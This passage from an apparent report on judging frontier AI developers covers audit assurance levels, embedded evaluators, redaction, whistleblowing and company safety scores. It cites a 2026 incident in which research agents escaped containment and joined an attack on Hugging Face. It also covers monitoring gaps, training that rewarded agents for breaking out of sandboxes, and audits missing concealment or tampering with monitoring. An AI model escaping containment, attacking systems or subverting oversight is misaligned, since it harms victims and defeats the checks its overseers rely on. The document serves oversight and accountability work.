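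A draft presidential order for a public-private body stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposed it, according to 李, in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree among themselves first, and the three companies went ahead without the government. They tentatively call their body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*.

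The planned authority would support outside testing before release, set rules for how developers report incidents, specify how they should carry out their voluntary promises, and certify auditors. The working group had not decided whether the authority should also test models itself. Common rules for reporting incidents would help most with sharing lessons, because a developer could compare a rival's failure with its own systems much more easily if both described failures in the same way.

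But a body that sets rules can exclude competitors more effectively than one that only passes on warnings. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the largest American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*. He said he objected to who writes the rules and whose interests they protect, not to safety rules themselves. His later conduct supports this, since in November Cohere joined Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and six other companies in signing the Paris call for AI safety and security, an international declaration that anyone can still sign. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that the signatories promised early warnings and common technical standards, though it is unclear how anyone will enforce these promises.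 Google and Meta had not signed.

An assessor should not count plans for a new body as sharing. Its founders share no lessons through it until it operates, and they can already send warnings through the Forum. 李 reports that the authority's first round of evaluations would probably not include Meta or many developers of open models. Meta has had a containment failure, so it and other developers need to learn from each other whether or not it joins.

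## What evidence an outsider can rely on

Most of what the public knows about how AI companies contain their models, report incidents and warn rivals comes from the companies. An outsider can rely on this information more if the company says what it does (transparency), somebody else checks (verification), and the checker can disagree with the company in public (independence).

In June 2026, for example, OpenAI could truthfully have announced that it monitored most of its internal coding work. A checker with a list of running jobs would have seen that the monitoring did not cover the hacking tests. Whether the public then heard about the gap would have depended on how independent the checker was.

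A company can offer verification, public disclosure or independent scrutiny without the other two. A confidential audit verifies a claim, but the public learns little from it. A critic who works only from published documents is completely independent but can verify very little.

### What each source can establish

| Source | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Company statement | What the company is willing to say in public | The company picks the subject and the wording |
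| Survey answer | Facts the company had no other reason to publish | Nobody checks it, and the person answering may not know |
| Filing under legal penalty | What the company will assert when a falsehood could cost it money | Often confidential, and an honest mistake is usually no offence |
| Outside review of a risk report | Whether the company's conclusion follows from its evidence | The company selects much of the evidence |
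| Audit | Whether practice matches policy in the areas the auditor samples | Problems elsewhere |
| Embedded evaluator | How the company works from week to week | The contract limits what the evaluator can see and publish |
| Whistleblower | What the company knew and kept back | One person's view, at some personal risk |
| Incident found by others | That a particular safeguard failed | No information about failures that nobody outside noticed |

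The table lists evidence roughly from weaker to stronger, but the last two sources are strong only on narrow points. Hugging Face's discovery of the July break-in led to proof that OpenAI's containment had failed, but one discovery cannot show how often containment fails.

A company's survey answer is more credible if it names someone who could contradict it. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI wrote that outside assessors had received early checkpoints of its o3 model and the final launch candidates. It named METR and Apollo Research among the groups it worked with, and either could have objected if this was wrong. OpenAI added that it reports assessors' findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant", which lets the company decide which findings are relevant.

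The threat of a penalty makes a company more truthful only if somebody can discover a false statement. California's SB 53 forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, and a large developer can be fined up to $1 million per violation. The law excuses statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. Officials have little to compare a company's quarterly summary of internal use with, so a careless company may be no less dangerous than a dishonest one but less likely to be prosecuted.

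ITPro reports that in November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI and said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. His claim is only an allegation, but the case may eventually produce better evidence than any voluntary report, because a court can order OpenAI to hand over documents and make its executives testify under oath.

When outsiders review a risk report, the company writes the argument and the reviewer looks for flaws in it. For METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk, Anthropic shared existing internal material and answered written and spoken questions, according to Charnock and colleagues. Such a reviewer can catch bad reasoning but may never learn of a document the company did not think to send.

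### Four levels of assurance

In January 2026 Miles Brundage, of the research institute AVERI, and many colleagues published *Frontier AI Auditing*. The paper defines frontier AI auditing as rigorous checking by third parties with deep, secure access to non-public information. The auditors verify a company's safety and security claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to state how much an audit proves.

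| Level | Time and rough cost | Access | Can detect | Can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months, $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of a model through a programming interface, and some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and glaring gaps in the paperwork | Gaps between paperwork and practice |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months, $1 million or more | Some of the model's internals, samples of training logs, decision records, interviews across departments | Sloppy safety work and cherry-picked test results | Problems outside the sample, and sustained concealment |
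| AAL-3, high | Years, perhaps several million dollars annually | Everything, with authority to examine any area | Most concealment, including major undisclosed training runs | Sophisticated tampering with the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, perhaps several million dollars annually | Tamper-evident records, unannounced inspections, several separate audit teams | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion |

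The costs are loose estimates, but cost is a poor reason to refuse an AAL-2 audit. American state laws start to treat a developer as large at $500 million in revenue, and $1 million is only 0.2% of that. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They thought the two higher levels were not yet feasible, but that AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 with heavy investment. They count METR's review of the sabotage report among the first AAL-1 audits.

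At the first two levels, auditors assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them. An AAL-2 auditor might repeat a company's tests, get the same results and confirm that the company followed its release procedure, but still not have ruled out a second model that the company hadn't disclosed.

An audit's findings can also be accurate for the system it examined but wrong for the company as a whole, which the paper calls an abstraction error. One example is "portfolio blindness", where the auditor examines the best-behaved system and misses a riskier one. An auditor who looked only at the version of GPT-5.6 Sol that customers used in July would have missed the research model that caused most of the trouble at Hugging Face. Another is "configuration drift", where the company gives a model a new tool or relaxes a filter after the audit, which may change the risk considerably even though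 the weights are the same.

For this reason, the paper recommends that each conclusion specify the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and its safeguards, and lapse when those conditions change. If a company refuses access without adequate justification, the auditor should infer that the withheld evidence is unfavorable, as financial auditors already do. An outside assessor can reasonably do the same with a company that refuses all audits.

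Some of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which all later agreed to assess OpenAI and would benefit from more demand for audits. But the contributors are frank about how auditing fails, citing Enron and Wirecard, two companies that collapsed in accounting scandals, as examples of what happens when auditors get most of their income from a few large clients. Frontier auditors will find this hard to avoid because there are so few frontier developers. At AAL-3, the paper therefore requires someone other than the audited company to pay for the audit.

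### Audit laws in Illinois and California

Illinois will require independent audits of large frontier developers from 1 January 2028. A compliance audit is useful because it tests whether a company does what it promised, which SB 53 leaves mostly to whistleblowers and journalists. It is much less useful if the promises are weak, because a company whose framework barely restricts internal use could pass easily. Readers therefore need to see the framework alongside the auditor's conclusion. A legal requirement also doesn't guarantee that an audit is thorough. One auditor may read documents for three weeks while another interviews staff for six months, and both may call the result an independent audit. Published assurance levels would help readers tell them apart.

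California's AB 1405, a bill introduced in 2025, provides for a public register in which AI auditors enrol with a state agency, and for a way to report their misconduct. A register makes it easier to find out who an auditor is and whether anyone has complained. It doesn't show that the auditor understands frontier models, and it doesn't require any developer to hire one.

### The promise of embedded evaluators

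An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer, with continuing access to its models, staff and records. Embedding evaluators was a change from the usual practice. In November 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* described third-party assessments as evaluations of models that confirm its safety claims or add evidence to them. An embedded evaluator can also look for problems the company has made no claims about.

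On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei pledged to embed independent evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same, with "employee-like access". Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later, according to Reuters. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that on 22 September OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for assessors, including time to fix findings before publication. Delaying publication makes sense for a flaw that an attacker could use, provided the delay has an end date.

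Anthropic's first choice of evaluator was Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly, and that Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. Faculty may well do good technical work, but Accenture risks a valuable relationship if Faculty publishes a harsh report. In an open letter that more than 200 researchers have signed, evaluators argue that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. They also ask for broad access, control over findings and protection from retaliation.

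The dispute over publication became public in mid-October. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict editorial control, because they feared evaluators could take trade secrets to rivals. The ideas under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators work, and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. A contract Reuters saw prohibited an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

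Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had previously worked with controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. Anthropic thereby conceded a good deal, since the right to approve a report is also the right to block it. OpenAI said that it was not seeking to approve full reports but would redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

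One person told Reuters that Anthropic's position in talks with some evaluators appeared to have shifted by 8 October. The company announced its terms on 15 October.

Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access for outside evaluators. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the second get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public. The third adds employee-like access, and so far only METR has it. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture.

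Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should not hold equity in a company they assess or depend on it financially. By that standard, METR is a more convincing choice than Faculty.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November:

- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, to examine whether models could covertly work against the company and whether its safeguards would notice.
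- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will review the company's alignment evaluations during Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* calls a six-week pilot.

- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training runs, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

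These are serious investigations, but they fall short of what Altman promised. Apollo may talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved, and must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with other employees who approach Apollo. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who points out that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

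The narrow scope matters more for judging conduct. None of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, as thezvi observes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo's work comes closest, because one claim it will test is that models have not tried to subvert the company's controls during internal use. Apollo's four months and its access to training data resemble parts of an AAL-2 audit, as defined in *Frontier AI Auditing*, but only for a small area of the company.

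### How independent was the Hugging Face inquiry?

An assessor's independence depends on at least four things: who chooses them, who pays them, what they can see and who edits their report. METR and Redwood Research's joint inquiry into the July attack was stronger on some of these than on others.

The investigators could work on OpenAI's premises only if the company invited them. Both groups had the necessary expertise and a reputation to protect, but after an accident a company could also invite more lenient investigators, or none.

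Money was probably the smallest problem. METR's stated policy is to take no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has accepted free model access and computing credits. Relying on donors keeps an assessor from depending on the company's fees but limits how many people it can send, and this inquiry had three.

Access was the weakest part. OpenAI first allowed two days on site, then extended this to six days over three visits. The investigators received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, said the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent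 assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The inquiry also left out how OpenAI responded to its own warnings, so it is much better evidence about the behaviour of the agents it studied than about the company's.

OpenAI redacted non-public information from the report. METR and Redwood also revised its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after OpenAI commented on it, but told Reuters that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. They also acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

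That admission is to their credit. It shows that an assessor who needs the next invitation has a reason to be tactful, even with complete freedom to publish. The inquiry nevertheless produced findings that embarrassed OpenAI, including the number of agents that joined the attack, so it is much better evidence than a company statement. A regulator that could order an investigation would not depend on being invited back.

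An evaluator's willingness to disappoint a developer is a useful sign of independence. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* page records that in February 2026 Apollo declined to give any formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. This public refusal is a reason to trust Apollo's favourable findings somewhat more.

### The case for redaction

Companies have good reasons to keep some things out of a public report. Anthropic says that some information relevant to its safety work would help malicious actors and that some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. An evaluator who moves between rival companies could also unintentionally pass secrets from one to another.

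The same fact can be both a trade secret and a safety finding. For example, a hypothetical report might say, "In 4% of training tasks, the scoring program rewarded agents for breaking out of their sandbox." A rival could learn something from this about how the company trains its agents, but it is also what a reader needs to know.

Tiered disclosure solves much of this. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that the company's board, and in some cases regulators, receive the full report while the public gets a summary or a redacted version. In the public version, the invented sentence could become "Training sometimes rewarded agents for breaking containment". Attackers and competitors would learn very little from it, because the figure and the method would appear only in the confidential version.

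Tiers leave open who decides what goes in each version. Apollo's terms with OpenAI handle this fairly well. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. METR has similar rights at Anthropic. Apollo's terms are weaker on what OpenAI employees tell it. Apollo can publish that information only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it may report that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

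OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for resolving disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and delaying publication. But no reports go to the government under the White House Accord, so there may be no American official who has seen both the full and redacted versions and can say whether a redaction was fair. SB 53 offers a partial model. When a developer redacts a document that the law requires it to publish, it must describe and justify the redactions, as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years.

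A report may contain redactions that it doesn't mention. METR and Redwood tested OpenAI's internal monitoring in the summer. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received 61 pages, the public got a broad summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what the company had redacted. An outsider should ask whether the contract allowed the assessor to mention redactions.

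### What whistleblowers add

An evaluator can examine only what they know to ask for, but an employee may know that the company left out a document, or that managers overruled a safety team in a meeting with no minutes. Even one employee who can speak safely makes it riskier for the company to mislead an evaluator, because the company cannot be sure that what it left out will stay hidden.

SB 53 protects only employees whose work is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law, to the attorney general, federal authorities, their superiors or colleagues with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. The law does not list embedded evaluators or journalists as recipients, so an employee who takes a concern to METR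 may have to rely on other laws or the company's own policy for protection.

This gap became important in the autumn of 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, saying they had violated its policies on accessing and handling sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. An outsider cannot tell who is right. But even if the dismissals were justified, employees who don't know what they may tell an evaluator will probably say less, and the evaluator's report will be worse.

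A published whistleblowing policy lets outsiders check a company's rules on raising concerns before a dispute begins. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute found that only one of the seven companies it assessed, OpenAI, had published its full policy. An assessor should look for a current version on each company's website and check whether it names the outside bodies that staff may contact, covers contractors and former employees, and allows private conversations with embedded evaluators. If a company keeps its policy internal, outsiders cannot tell whether staff are silent because they have no concerns.

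## Combining the criteria into one judgement

An insurer or a legislator may want a single answer to whether a company develops its models responsibly. To combine five ratings into one answer, an assessor has to decide how much each counts, whether strength on one criterion can make up for weakness on another, and how to treat missing evidence. Three groups of researchers have already made these choices in scoring AI companies.

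### Three ways to score a company

The Future of Life Institute relies on expert judgement. Its 2026 index sorts 37 indicators, such as bug bounties and whistleblowing policies, into six domains. Seven outside experts gave each of the nine companies a letter grade in the domains they knew about, and decided for themselves which indicators mattered most. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each domain, then averaged the six domains. Anthropic came first with a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Individual experts' grades are confidential, so a reader can't tell whether the gap between two companies is larger than the experts' disagreements.

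*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores 12 safety frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It considers only what companies had put in writing. The criteria are individually weighted within four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. A framework gets 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention, and "we will" earns more than "we may consider". Anthropic scored 34%, OpenAI 33% and the median company 18%. The researchers published their reasons for all 780 scores, so a company can challenge any of them.

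In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned eight commitments, which 16 companies made in 2023 and 2024, into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company scored 1 on an indicator if, by the end of 2024, it had published enough evidence that it had kept that part of its promise, and 0 otherwise. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%.

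Yes-or-no questions still require judgement. Two researchers scored all the items separately and at first agreed on only 76% of them. The paper also gives two different averages for the security of model weights, 17% and 23%, because it lists Palantir at 0% in the text and 100% in the table of results.

Four companies appear in all three studies:

| Company | Future of Life Institute (A+ = 4.3) | Stelling and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
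|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 34% | 80% |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 33% | 83% |
| Google | 2.01 | 20% | 77% |
| Meta | 1.32 | 21% | 67% |

The two studies rank the companies in a similar order, but their percentages mean different things. Wang and colleagues gave credit for meeting a minimum standard, whereas Stelling and colleagues measured companies against industries with decades of practice. A company can therefore truthfully quote only its 83% while a critic truthfully quotes its 33%.

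### How little the scores cover internal conduct

Two of the institute's 37 indicators directly concern the five criteria. One covers monitoring and control of models during internal use, and the other covers reporting serious incidents to governments and peers. If the experts had weighted all indicators in a domain equally, these two would make up about 6% of the overall score, and four public benchmarks, which test finished models, would make up about 7%. Other indicators, such as outside testing before release, relate to the criteria less directly.

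Seven of the 30 indicators in the White House study are relevant. Three cover weight security, and four cover sharing information with companies and governments. None covers how a company supervises its unreleased models or how quickly it warns a victim.

The study by Stelling and colleagues is the closest in subject matter, since its criteria include security, decision-making, audits and information sharing. Its results help identify gaps in what companies promise. For example, none of the 12 frameworks commits the company to letting outside evaluators report their findings without interference. But a framework cannot show how a company responded to a particular alert. An assessor can use all three studies as background, but most of the evidence on conduct has to come from elsewhere.

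### Promises, procedures and conduct

A promise is what a company says it will do. A procedure is the set of people, tools and instructions it has put in place to do it. Conduct is what its staff do. OpenAI's commitment to halt development at a dangerous threshold is a promise. Its rule that staff should pause a run within 30 minutes of a serious alert is a procedure, and whether they do so at the next serious alert is conduct.

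The three can differ widely at one company. Stelling and colleagues gave xAI 75% for its commitment to publish risk information, but they note that it had promised to share evaluation results and then released Grok 4 without a model card. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found Meta's written whistleblowing policy reasonable, but marked Meta down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which restricts what a person may say about the company.

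An assessor should use a company's promises to decide what to check, and base the rating on its conduct wherever there is any evidence of it. Procedures matter too, because evidence of conduct often covers only a few unusual days. A company that stopped one dangerous training run may have done so only because the right engineer happened to be on call. A tested procedure makes it more likely that the next engineer would also stop such a run.

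A company can avoid being penalised for broken promises by promising nothing. The remedy is to hold every company to the same basic standard, whether or not it has promised to meet it. A specific promise earns some extra credit for as long as the company keeps it.

### When to average and when to cap

The institute's overall score is an average, so a good grade in one domain makes up for a bad one in another. This table shows the calculation for the two highest-scoring companies, using the published letter grades and the American grade-point scale.

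| Domain | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ (2.3) | C+ (2.3) |
| Current harms | B- (2.7) | C (2.0) |
| Safety frameworks | B- (2.7) | C+ (2.3) |
| Existential safety | D+ (1.3) | D+ (1.3) |
| Governance and accountability | B (3.0) | C (2.0) |
| Information sharing | B+ (3.3) | B- (2.7) |
| **Average of these grades** | **2.55** | **2.10** |
| **Published score** | **2.66** | **2.28** |
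| **Weakest domain** | **D+** | **D+** |

The published scores are higher for all nine companies, probably because the institute averages exact scores and rounds down when it assigns letters. OpenAI's 2.28, for instance, is just below the 2.3 needed for a C+. The table of results lists it as a C, but the accompanying text calls it a C+.

Anthropic clearly has the highest average, but the two leading companies tie if each company's overall grade is its lowest domain grade. Six of the nine companies would then get an F, including Meta, whose average is four times Mistral's. Both leaders score lowest on existential safety, which concerns preparation for AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. A reader can infer from the tie that neither company has a convincing plan for such systems, but not which one supervises today's agents better.

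Averaging works well when several measurements are of the same thing, such as seven experts' opinions of one policy, because their errors partly cancel out. It also works when two weaknesses cause separate harms. For example, a company that shares few lessons but warns victims promptly does less harm than one that fails at both.

Averaging misleads when a protection needs every step to work. Suppose a company notices 90% of its agents' escapes but stops only 20% of those in time to prevent damage. The average is 55%, but the company stops only 18% of all escapes in time (0.9 × 0.2). Noticing every escape would raise that to 20%, while doubling the share of noticed escapes it stops in time would raise it to 36%. OpenAI's staff noticed the suspicious run on 27 June and let it continue, so better detection alone would not have helped.

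Between the five criteria, some failures are serious enough to cap the overall result at "poor":

- The company let agents keep running after a serious warning that it had not resolved.
- It knew that an outsider or a single employee could copy the weights of a dangerous model, and did not fix the problem.
- It knowingly misled a government, an evaluator or a victim about an incident.

Good performance elsewhere cannot make up for the first two. Good relations with regulators do not help the people harmed by an escaped agent, and nobody can recall stolen weights. The third undermines the other ratings, since most of the evidence for them comes from the company itself.

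A cap hides differences between companies, and a company already at the cap cannot raise its overall result by improving elsewhere. It also magnifies mistakes, because the lowest of several uncertain grades is often the one the assessor graded too harshly. An assessor should therefore apply a cap only for a documented failure, not just a low grade, and lift it once outsiders have tested the repair. The assessor should also publish the five separate ratings alongside the overall result, so that readers who disagree with the cap can ignore it.

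### What to do when evidence is missing

A company may have published nothing about a safeguard because disclosure would weaken it or because the safeguard doesn't exist. Wang and colleagues score both cases as zero. They defend this partly as fair, since companies control their own scores by choosing what to publish. Scoring this way also encourages disclosure. But "0% for weight security" means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, and a reader can easily mistake it for a finding that the weights are unprotected.

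The Future of Life Institute's experts disagreed about how to treat a lack of information when they judged whistleblowing at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral. Some found little to evaluate, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation there. The absence of reports is weak evidence in a company's favour, because frightened employees don't report retaliation either.

It is better to rate the practice as unknown and show how much the missing rating could change the result. Suppose an assessor rates a company from 0 to 4 on each criterion. The company gets 3 for containment, 3 for consultation, 2 for reporting and 2 for sharing lessons, and nothing is known about its weight security. Depending on the missing rating, its average could be from 2.0 to 2.8 and its lowest rating from 0 to 2. The assessor can then say that the company looks fairly good on the known criteria, but that its security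 could change the verdict.

A company's silence is harder to excuse when other companies have published evidence on the same point. For each weight-security indicator in the White House study, at least one company had published evidence that met it, so the others could probably have disclosed something without helping anyone steal their weights.

### Comparing companies of different sizes and countries

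An assessor should leave out questions that don't apply to a company, instead of awarding points for them. In the White House study, every company was scored on the same questions, and 14 of the 16 got full scores for marking AI-generated sound and images, many of them because they made no models that produce either. The average score was 92%, but only 84% among the eight companies that did make such models.

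A small company with dangerous models shouldn't be held to a lower standard. If it cannot afford staff to watch its agents at night, it can run fewer agents and stop them in the evening. Small companies can also do better than the leading companies on particular points. In the framework study, companies outside the five that the researchers counted as the frontier had the highest score on 16 of the 65 criteria.

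Differences in law make companies harder to compare. American companies often publish voluntary commitments, while binding rules require Chinese companies to register algorithms and pass security assessments before launch. The Future of Life Institute gives its experts a summary of Chinese regulation for each domain, so that they don't treat the lack of an American-style document as proof that a company does nothing. An assessor should ask what a rule achieves and whether the company follows it. A Chinese security assessment might show that somebody checked a model before release, but it gives little information about containment during training, since no binding national rule in China explicitly addresses frontier risks.

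A precaution protects people equally well whether or not the law required it, so a rating of current risk should count required and voluntary precautions equally. The distinction matters more for predicting what a company will do where no law applies. The institute's reviewers thought Z.ai's grade for its safety framework largely reflected Chinese regulation rather than the company's own leadership. American companies that published more after California required it may likewise have been responding to the law.

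### How much credit to give for admitting an incident

Disclosing an incident should raise a company's rating for reporting, but it should not erase the failure from its rating for containment. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing that its models breached three companies, but the breaches should still lower its containment rating. Rating the two separately gives companies a reason to report incidents without letting disclosure excuse carelessness.

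A company can already draw more criticism for being candid than for staying silent. According to the institute, only OpenAI disclosed how outside testing related to its internal use of models, and it admitted that this testing finished only after a period of broad internal use. Only OpenAI was then advised to assess the risks of internal use earlier, though some of the other eight companies may do the same. The advice was sound, but an assessor should ask every company the same question and record any refusal to answer.

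Incident counts should also be compared as rates. Twelve incidents in a million hours of monitored agent work is a lower rate than three in 100,000 hours, or 30 per million. Even rates can mislead if one company monitors less or defines incidents more narrowly, so how a company found, stopped and reported an incident is more informative than how many it published.

### Raising the score without improving the practice

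Stelling and colleagues calculated that a framework combining the best provisions from all 12 companies would score 54%, three times the median. They take this as a sign that companies could do much better. But a company with a typical score could also triple it by copying its rivals' best paragraphs, without changing anything its engineers do. The risk of a fine in California makes such copying less attractive.

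Joining an organisation is even easier. All 16 companies in the White House study belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, which earned each of them a point for having a forum for sharing information. Wang and colleagues sensibly withheld the further point for sharing information about risks, since they had no clear evidence that companies did so in the consortium.

A company can also lower the standard it has to meet. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI's Grok 4 exceeded the draft framework's thresholds on hacking tests, and that xAI removed specific capability thresholds from the final version in August 2025, a month after releasing the model. An assessor can find such changes by comparing each new version of a framework with the last one, and should ask the company for the reason.

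Assessors need some fixed questions to track progress, but a company that knows every question in advance can prepare for them. A good compromise is to keep a core set of questions and add checks that the company cannot choose, such as a review of the access records for a randomly selected day. Evidence from people the company doesn't control, such as the date on which a victim received a warning, is even harder for the company to embellish.

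### The five criteria in one table

An assessor can start with one question for each criterion:

| Criterion | Question to ask | Strongest evidence an outsider can get | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment and supervision | Which agents are running without monitoring, and who can stop them? | An embedded evaluator's test of the monitors and shutdown, checked against a full list of running jobs | A run continues after an unexplained alert |
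| Weight security | What is the strongest attacker the defences can stop, and who tested that? | An outside team's published conclusion, with the date and the systems it covers | The company names no attacker, or the claim leaves out some copies of the weights |
| Consulting governments | What would you have changed if officials had objected? | Dated records of access and of resulting changes, confirmed by the agency | Officials first see the model after the company has committed to its plan |
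| Reporting incidents | How long after the first suspicion did you warn those affected? | A timeline that the recipients confirm | Victims learn of the incident from someone else |
| Sharing safety lessons | Which of your failures has helped a rival avoid one? | A rival's confirmation that it received a warning and acted on it | Rivals learn of the failure from the news |
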